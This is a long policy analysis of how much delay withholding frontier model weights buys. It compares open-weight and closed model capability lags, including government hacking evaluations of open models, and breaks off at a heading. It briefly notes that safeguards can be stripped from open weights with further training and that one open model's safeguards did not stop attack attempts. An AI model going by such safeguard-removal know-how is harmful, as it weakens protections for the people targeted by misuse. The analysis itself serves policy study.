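# How much delay withholding frontier AI weights buys when training data and code are public

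## What is withheld, what stays public, and what counts as delay?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run, study and change the model. The companies with the strongest models, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the output. Other developers, many of them Chinese, put their weights online for anyone to download.

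Some governments have considered forbidding or licensing the publication of model weights. Much of the case for such a restriction is about time. Supporters hope it will slow harmful use and let defenders prepare, as Commey (2026) describes the argument in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. But keeping one company's weights private leaves other ways to get a model with the same capabilities. A well-funded group can build a model of its own using complete training programs and huge collections of training text that are already public. The delay from a restriction therefore depends on what goes into a model and how much of that is public.

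### The ingredients

Training starts from random weights. The developer feeds in text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. This stage, called pre-training, supplies most of the model's knowledge and uses most of the computing. Post-training then teaches the model to reason, follow instructions and act as an agent, which means carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser.

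*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on a family of six models, gives figures for the training sequence. The developers pre-trained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. They then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, in a middle stage that also increased the length of document it can handle. For post-training, they used reinforcement learning to train five separate versions, each in one domain such as search or tool use. Each version attempts tasks in a sandbox or with a simulated user, a checking program scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers then merged the five versions into one model, looked for what it still did badly, and trained it on demonstrations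 of those tasks. Post-training took 13.3 days.

The remaining ingredient is computing power. Training compute is the total arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of weights used for each token, times the number of tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights but uses only 23.6 billion of them on any one token, so pre-training it on 15.1 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A group with every file the university published would still have to own or rent the machines to do this. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* relays OpenAI's statement that it trained that model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do this arithmetic.

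### Who publishes what

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI brought to the European market in September 2026, is a closed frontier model, meaning that it was one of the most capable models at that date and its developer keeps the weights private. Customers send requests and get answers back. The training data is mostly secret too. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text but names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It describes the rest in general terms: other material from the public web, data from partners, user interactions with products such as ChatGPT, examples of office work commissioned from experienced professionals, and synthetic text written by earlier OpenAI models. An outsider could gather much of the web material, but not the partners' data, the user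 conversations or the commissioned work.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else its developer withholds. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a current example with 2.8 trillion weights. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026 with a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure. Moonshot did not release the training data, and NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size of the training text and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed. The term "open-source" in that headline is loose but common press usage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models with that label are only open-weight, since their developers release neither the training code nor the datasets.

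A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and its training data, or the full recipe for that data. K2-Horizon is one example. The university published 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data, 380 checkpoints (snapshots of the weights at successive points in training), logs, and 17 code repositories. For the later stages, it released the programs that generate the data so others can reproduce it. Few developers release this much, and those who do are not at the frontier. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) concede in *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a fully open Swiss model, that models like theirs are still less capable than open-weight ones.

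*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for pre-training disclosure, to check how sharp the line between open-weight and fully open is in practice. None of the 27 open-weight releases gave access to the training code or enough information for someone else to reproduce the data, while all 14 releases in the more open group provided both. That split is partly a result of the method, because Islam and Zaman sorted the models by much the same features. The sorting explains less of their finding that only two of the 41 releases reported the compute of the final training run to the audit's standard. Even when a developer releases everything else, outsiders often have to guess how much compute a repeat would take.

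Public data and code also let someone train a from-scratch replica, which is a new model of comparable ability trained from random starting weights. The replica's weights will differ from the original's, but only its abilities need to match. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of model designs, is a small example of a case where the recipe is public and the weights are not. It came with weights for 16 models, but only training recipes and test results for 48 others, because only the first group had clearance for release. Anyone who wants those 48 has to retrain them.

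Closed frontier models pose a harder problem because nobody outside OpenAI can rerun OpenAI's recipe. Anyone trying to replicate GPT-6 Astra would have to use other people's data and code and reach the same level with a different recipe. The "public" training data and code in this debate are what is available to the field, and they seldom include those used to train the model a government wants to restrict.

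### Why publication is final

A company that withholds its weights can still release them later, but it cannot reverse publication. Bengio and colleagues explain that a hosting site can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or upload it elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a repair on those copies.

Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The news site Forkast reports 2.78 million downloads of the model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. Many of those will be repeat or automatic downloads, but even a few dozen copies in different countries would be impossible to recall.

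Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips working together, as Commey notes, so most people who can store the model cannot run it on their own hardware. They can rent the chips, though, and the cost of running a fixed set of weights tends to fall.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used, as well as the ability to recall it. Much of that control can lie outside the weights. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable 5 to the public and offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The two models have the same weights, but Anthropic adds safeguards to Fable 5 against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It can tighten these safeguards at any time because every request passes through servers it controls. Someone running the weights on a private machine would have the model without them. Safeguards trained into the weights last longer, but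 Bengio and colleagues report that users can remove them from open-weight models with a little further training.

### Lag and delay

People who argue about weight restrictions often quote a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and another kind of model, such as an open-weight one, reaching it. Researchers can observe this lag, but to observe the delay a rule causes, they would have to compare what happens with the rule to what happens without it, and only one of those will occur.

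Take some ability, *c*; finding exploitable flaws in software, say. Call *c* freely available from the first date on which people outside the leading lab can run and modify a model that has it, without asking the lab's permission. Several routes lead there. The lab may publish its own weights, another developer may publish weights that are as good, or someone may train a replica. Each route has a date, and the earliest one settles the matter:

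availability(*c*) = min(own release, another developer's open weights, replica)

delay bought(*c*) = availability(*c*) with the rule − availability(*c*) without it

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar comparison called marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The delay bought is the same sort of comparison, made between dates rather than levels of risk.

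In a hypothetical example, a leading lab finishes a model with ability *c* and would publish the weights immediately, at month 0. A foreign developer will publish open weights with the same ability at month 5, and a replica will be ready at month 12. If the lab's own government forbids it from publishing, the foreign release still goes ahead, so ability *c* becomes available at month 5 instead of month 0. Under the definition, the rule causes a five-month delay.

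A rule that bound every publisher in the world would also prevent the foreign release. Anyone who can pay for a training run could still train a replica, so availability for them would move to month 12. Given these dates, twelve months is the longest they would wait, because weights can also be stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Everyone else would wait longer, because they need somebody to publish the replica, which the same rule forbids.

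The result is quite different if the lab never meant to publish, which is the normal position of the leading companies with their best models. In that case, *c* becomes freely available at month 5 through the foreign release, with or without a national rule, so the rule adds no delay.

| Would the lab have published? | Whom the rule binds | Available without the rule | Available with the rule | Delay bought |
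|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, at month 0 | Developers in the lab's country | Month 0 | Month 5 | 5 months |
| Yes, at month 0 | Every publisher | Month 0 | Month 12 | At most 12 months |
| No | Developers in the lab's country | Month 5 | Month 5 | None |
| No | Every publisher | Month 5 | Month 12 | At most 7 months |

In the last two rows, an observer would measure a five-month lag between the closed model and the best open weights, but the delay caused by the restriction is zero in one row and up to seven months in the other. The lag equals the delay only in the first row, where the lab would have published immediately and the rule doesn't change the foreign developer's release date. Anyone who reads a five-month lag as a five-month delay assumes both conditions, usually without saying so.

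A lab may also withhold weights for a time and then publish them. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it, by Commey's count. If the lab in the example had planned to wait three months before publishing, a national rule would add two months of delay.

The rule can also change the dates. A group that was willing to wait and download someone else's model has more reason to train its own once it can't, and in Commey's model people put more effort into finding a substitute when access is worth more to them. This brings the later dates forward and shortens the delay. The rule might instead push those dates back if other developers were relying on the leading lab's weights or outputs to build their own models. The table holds every date fixed, so it is a first approximation.

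The dates are also unknown in advance. Commey treats each route as an independent random waiting time with a constant rate of arrival, λ. The rates then add, so the average wait for the first arrival is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …). If two routes would each take twelve months on average, the average wait is six months when both are open, because either one might come in early. Blocking one therefore adds six months on average, whereas a table like the one above would show no gain because both routes have the same expected date. Independence is a strong assumption, as Commey acknowledges, because one published advance in training methods would speed up several routes together.

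A smaller measurement problem is which release date to use. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. A lag measured to the first date counts the ability as freely available while Moonshot could still withdraw access. Eleven days is a small difference, but it matters more because the lags in question are months rather than years.

The observed lag is still a necessary input because it is the most direct evidence of how long the open-weight route takes. Without it, the month 5 in the example would remain a made-up figure.

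## How far behind closed models are the best downloadable models?

On 3 December 2026, the strongest downloadable model was about as capable as the strongest closed model had been 93 days earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag from one company's test scores. Other measurements of the lag from 2026 range from about two to eight months. Much of that spread comes from the methods, since two measurements of the same model in the same month differ by a factor of four.

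### From test scores to months

To measure the lag, an analyst puts every model on one scale of ability and records the best closed score and the best open-weight score at each date. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On a chart of scores against dates, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. The vertical distance is the number of points by which the best closed model is ahead today.

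Raschka's 93-day figure is based on the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on the Progress Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before the weights came out. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days by then. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, a vertical gap of 31 points.

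The difficult step is making the scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and it only separates models for a while. At first they all score near zero, and a year or two later the good ones all score near 100%. No single benchmark is informative for the whole period from 2023 to 2026. The research institute Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The underlying method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, both on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope *a*, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability rises:

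expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all the capability and difficulty values together to match the recorded scores as closely as possible. If a 2024 model was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new one is. Such overlaps let Epoch compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they have no benchmark in common.

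Epoch scores only models with at least four benchmark results, and it rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. It set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

The number of months a one-point gap represents depends on how fast closed models were improving at the time. In Epoch's data from May 2026, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158.2, so OpenAI gained about eight points in eight and a half months, or roughly one point a month.

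Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that the best open-weight model lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the closed frontier was not clearly better. The average gap in score was eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The four-month estimate seems odd because OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by eight points.

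Most of this is explained by how Epoch defines "not clearly better". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch refits the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in as few as 5% of those refits. Epoch reports that the average lag would be six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's.

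The estimated lag for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, depends heavily on the rule used. K2.6 scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so on best estimates K2.6 was at least five months behind. But a two-point lead is small when the uncertainty interval on each score is about ten points wide. If the lenient rule counted Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 (153.7) as matched, and the first clearly better model was Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, the lag would be two and a half months. The lenient rule is useful for estimating the earliest date at which an open model might have caught up, but the six-month figure is better for estimating when it probably did.

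### What the estimates show since 2024

An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from October 2025, put the average lag since January 2023 at three months and about seven points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the earlier figure averages almost three years and the later one only five months. The scale also changed between the two estimates. OpenAI's o3 has 144.2 points in the October data and 147.3 in the May data, while GPT-5 has 150 in both, so the gap between them roughly halved although neither model changed.

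A series based on Artificial Analysis's older scale, the Intelligence Index, seems to show the opposite trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured how far 23 open models trailed closed models on their release days. Each had set a new open-weight record by June 2026. The lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) drew a line through a similar series, which would reach zero on 3 December 2026.

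Dborin did not believe the forecast and repeated the exercise on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The lag across them averaged just under five months over the whole period, with almost no trend. Coding was the big exception, where the lag shrank from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other measures, it grew moderately. Raschka measured 93 days on the date the forecast was for.

The early part of the series that shows a shrinking lag is also unreliable. Its index consists of tests that are hard for today's models, so older models cluster near the bottom, and yaroslavvb concedes that their order is noisy. The Progress Index should measure older models better, because Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate from item response theory, the family of methods that includes the ECI's formula. On the Progress Index, the lag rises and falls with no clear trend.

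| Open-weight model | Weights published | Months behind at release | Source and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 2.3 | Raschka, Progress Index |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 | yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 | Raschka, Progress Index |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 | yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index |
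| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3.1 | Raschka, Progress Index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.1 | Raschka, Progress Index |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 5.7 | Raschka, Progress Index |

Ergo, in the last row, is the best American open-weight model, and it is about three months further behind the closed models than the best Chinese one. The short lags of 2026 therefore depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish, which matters for any rule that binds only one country.

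DeepSeek-R1 is the usual example of how fast open models catch up. The Chinese company DeepSeek published it on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It is disputable whether R1 had caught up by then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts R1 12 points behind o1 on its own mix of tests. By that measure, open models matched o1 only with a revised R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

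Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) because each era made the previous one's tests obsolete. For each era, they chose tests from that period and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. They suggest that rivals work out the leader's advances and copy them, partly through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

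The halving of the catch-up time is doubtful. It rests on only three eras, and the analysts used their own judgement to pick the models and tests. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on those tests, and the first open model to match it, GLM-5.2, came six months later. If GPT-5.2 is the starting point for the agent era, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of about 30% rather than half. The more useful result is that open models recently took five or six months to match a specific closed model on tests that the analysts mostly ran themselves.

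Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag using a different measure, METR's time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. The report also puts the ECI gap on 1 September 2026 at five points, below the eight-point average earlier in the year. That figure is weak evidence about the average because it covers a single day, five weeks after the release of Kimi K3.

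### Why the lag is shortest on release day

Raschka's table entries and Epoch's averages are closer than they look, because a lag measured on the day an open model is released is a low point. The lag then grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model, when it drops again.

Open models can be four or five months behind on average even if each release is only two or three months behind, because the lag grows between releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, 95 days behind by Raschka's measure, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days later. If no better open model came out in between, the lag grew from 95 days to 195 over those 100 days, averaging 145 days (4.8 months), and then fell to 64 when K3.1 Pro came out. Any better open model in the interval would lower that average.

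The same arithmetic applies to particular abilities, which are what matter for a weight restriction. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro gave open-weight users a range of new abilities on one day, from just above Kimi K3's level up to its own. Closed models had reached the top of that range 64 days earlier and could have reached the bottom as much as 195 days earlier. The 64-day release-day figure is therefore the shortest wait for any ability in the range, and treating it as typical understates the lag.

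### Public and private tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, was 2.2 months behind closed models on the Intelligence Index, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested it and put it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months.

CAISI's statistical method is similar to the ECI's but simpler. It works with individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, gives each question a difficulty, and uses the same slope for all of them. The choice of tests matters more than the method. On well-known public tests, V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. It scored 90% against Opus's 91% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 97% against 92% on a set of competition mathematics problems. It did much worse on two tests whose questions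 are not public, scoring 44% against 60% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, and 46% against 63% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

The most likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, which they can do without leaking the answers into the training data. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build many practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark and train on those with reinforcement learning. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight developers do it more aggressively, and warns that its own estimate may therefore be too low.

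Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) tallies the results on the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. CAISI, by contrast, committed to its tests before it saw the results.

The eight-month estimate may be too long. Running an open model with the wrong settings can lower its score and make the lag look longer than it is. CAISI guarded against this by using DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproducing the company's own GPQA-Diamond result. The weighting is a bigger concern. CAISI gives five fields equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine it ran on V4 Pro. ARC-AGI-2 therefore counted as much as all three mathematics tests together, and V4 Pro was strong in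 mathematics. A different weighting would probably give a shorter lag, though one as short as two months is unlikely.

Artificial Analysis found a similar drop when it rebuilt its Intelligence Index as version 5 in October 2026. Private test sets or hidden answers account for 60% of the new score, and the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On the new version, it scores 46, eleven points behind GPT-6 Astra.

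The 12-point gap understated how far behind downloadable models were at the time, because Moonshot had not yet published the Kimi model's weights. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, lists GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the best models then downloadable. Both scored 32, which was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The gap shrank to 12 points when Moonshot released the Kimi weights a week later.

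Privacy can't fully explain the wider gap, since Artificial Analysis also removed three tests, added two and gave more weight to long practical tasks. Open models can also compete with closed models on some private tests. FrontierCode 2.0 is a private set of 132 programming tasks from the company Cognition, which grades each answer by whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. 杨 reports 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This fits Dborin's finding that open models have gained most in coding.

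Lags in narrower fields also tend to exceed Epoch's four-month average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

People who use the models make the same complaint less formally. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it, though Kimi K3 may score higher on the tests they chose. *On Kimi K3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, likewise predicts that the model will do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and notes that its preliminary ECI score falls exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. These are opinions, and the quality of the surrounding software is separate from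 that of the weights. Mozilla provides some measured support, reporting that Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work. Under the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

### Unmatched levels and unreleased models

Every lag cited so far is the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match. Policymakers usually want to know when an open model will match today's best closed model, which nobody can observe yet. Analysts have measured only the gaps that open models have already closed, so the average leaves out any gap that is proving unusually hard to close. The measured lag will be similar to the future one if open models are keeping pace, but it is too low if they are falling behind.

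The backward figure also doesn't measure how much ability separates the models. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, matching the 3.4-month-old GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, as yaroslavvb notes. On CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out a day later. Its odds were therefore about twelve times as high. A constant four-month lag will leave a larger difference in ability whenever closed models improve faster.

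The lag behind closed models could also be several months longer than the published estimates, which use release dates, if it were measured from the end of training, because a company has a model before its customers do. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable.

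Open developers also finish their models before they publish them, so the lag should include only the difference between their delay and that of closed companies. Moonshot, for instance, sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before releasing the weights, on top of whatever time it spent on testing. Cloutier and colleagues allow that closed companies may spend longer on safety testing, so the correction probably lengthens the lag, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

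Some models never reach the public. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no ECI score, because it can only score models with enough public results. If a company keeps its strongest model for its own use, the measured closed frontier is too low, and open models look closer to the true frontier than they are.

The delay bought by withholding weights starts on the date the company would otherwise have published them, so time spent on private testing before then doesn't count toward it. That time does count toward how long a dangerous ability exists before it becomes freely available.

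### A defensible range

For general ability, a reasonable estimate is that downloadable weights as good as a closed model are released four to eight months after that model's public release. The low end is Epoch's average under its lenient rule, and the high end is CAISI's result. Mozilla's estimate and the daily average of Raschka's figures are both a little above the low end. If a calculation needs a single number, six months is a fair choice because it is both Epoch's average under its stricter rule and the time open models took to match GPT-5.2.

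The figures of two or three months are based on a new open model's top score on the day it comes out, mostly on public tests. They are a useful warning of how early an ability might become available, but they are too short as an average. Most of the known biases make the lag look shorter than it is. These include tuning to public tests, measuring on release day and leaving out unreleased closed models. Bad settings for open models and CAISI's heavy weight on a few tests make the lag look longer.

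The upper end is less certain than the lower end because it comes from a single evaluator's assessment of a model released in April 2026, before Kimi K3. The rebuilt Intelligence Index suggests that open models still did worse on private tests in October, but Artificial Analysis reports that gap in points. Converting it to months would require older closed models' scores on the same new tests.

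## Is the lag different for dangerous capabilities?

In hacking, the best downloadable models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, about the same as in general ability. Nobody has measured the lag in biology, the other main worry. The hacking figure depends on what counts as catching up. A downloadable model that breaks into a test network once in ten tries may still be much less reliable than the closed model it has supposedly matched.

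### Short tasks and a simulated network

The most detailed comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave results for two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, each on a specific skill such as finding flaws in a program. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest 8 normally require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and this held at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which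 was five months older.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone, using up to 100 million tokens. AISI generally ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the best model at hacking.

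AISI summarizes this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on the network.

AI hacking ability can advance a lot in a few months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat the trend by a wide margin. AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

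People who wait for an open model also pay less. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

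The study has several limits, most of which AISI points out. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly. The network has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. When a model gets stuck, AISI can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or just can't sustain a long plan. AISI has only a few such networks, and it treats their results as weaker evidence than results from the 70 tasks.

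### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the next open model to take the lead. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights did. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

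The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches on the way to a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. At the most severe stage, an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached that stage for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it for 20 on average.

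These results are preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. To measure full ability, they switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone planning a crime, the practical gap may therefore be smaller than the gap in scores.

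Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, the company reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, with the same base model. The gain therefore came from post-training and took about two months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai decided to withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards.

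CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists an ExploitBench score of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, so on this one test GLM-5.3 nearly matched a closed model four months older. But GLM-5.3's score was reported by Z.ai itself, which concedes that the model is better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them deeply. On 16 October, Epoch AI published a longer lag of six to seven months, based on the Cyber ECI, a version of its capabilities index for hacking. GLM-5.3 was the best open model on that index.

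It isn't clear that open models are further behind in hacking than in other areas. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 equal to a four-month-old model in hacking and to the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall. Epoch, by contrast, estimates a longer lag in hacking than its four-month general average, but most of the difference disappears under its stricter rule.

### One success or many

The Last Ones shows how much the lag depends on the level of performance an analyst chooses. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed the attack in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 111 days after the announcement. If one complete attack is enough, the lag was about three and a half months, or a little over three if hosted access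 counts.

Kimi K3 succeeded in only one run, though, so it had not shown that it could match Mythos Preview's three. The lag at that level was already longer than three and a half months and still growing. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed six of ten runs.

| Result on The Last Ones | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 complete attack in 10 runs | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 3.5 months |
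| At least 3 in 10 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None in tests up to July 2026 | More than 3.5 months |
| At least 6 in 10 | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | None in tests up to July 2026 | 2 months or more |
| Average of at least 16 steps | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Almost 6 months |

The second and third rows give minimum lags because open models had not yet reached those levels when the institutes tested Kimi K3. The minimum is shorter in the third row only because closed models reached that level later. Requiring more reliability means both closed and open models qualify later, so it doesn't always lengthen the lag.

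Ten runs are also too few to measure reliability well. A model with a true success rate of 30% would complete at most one of ten runs about 15% of the time, so Kimi K3 could have been as reliable as the first Mythos Preview and had bad luck. It was almost certainly less reliable than the newer version, because a model with a 60% success rate would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time.

Luck affects the date of the first success even more. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten runs 35% of the time. If that had happened to Kimi K3, the first open-weight success would have come later, from another model or another round of tests. The average number of steps completed is less affected by luck because every run contributes to it. Kimi K3 averaged one more step than Opus 4.6, which came out almost six months before Kimi K3's weights.

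### Which threshold matters for which threat

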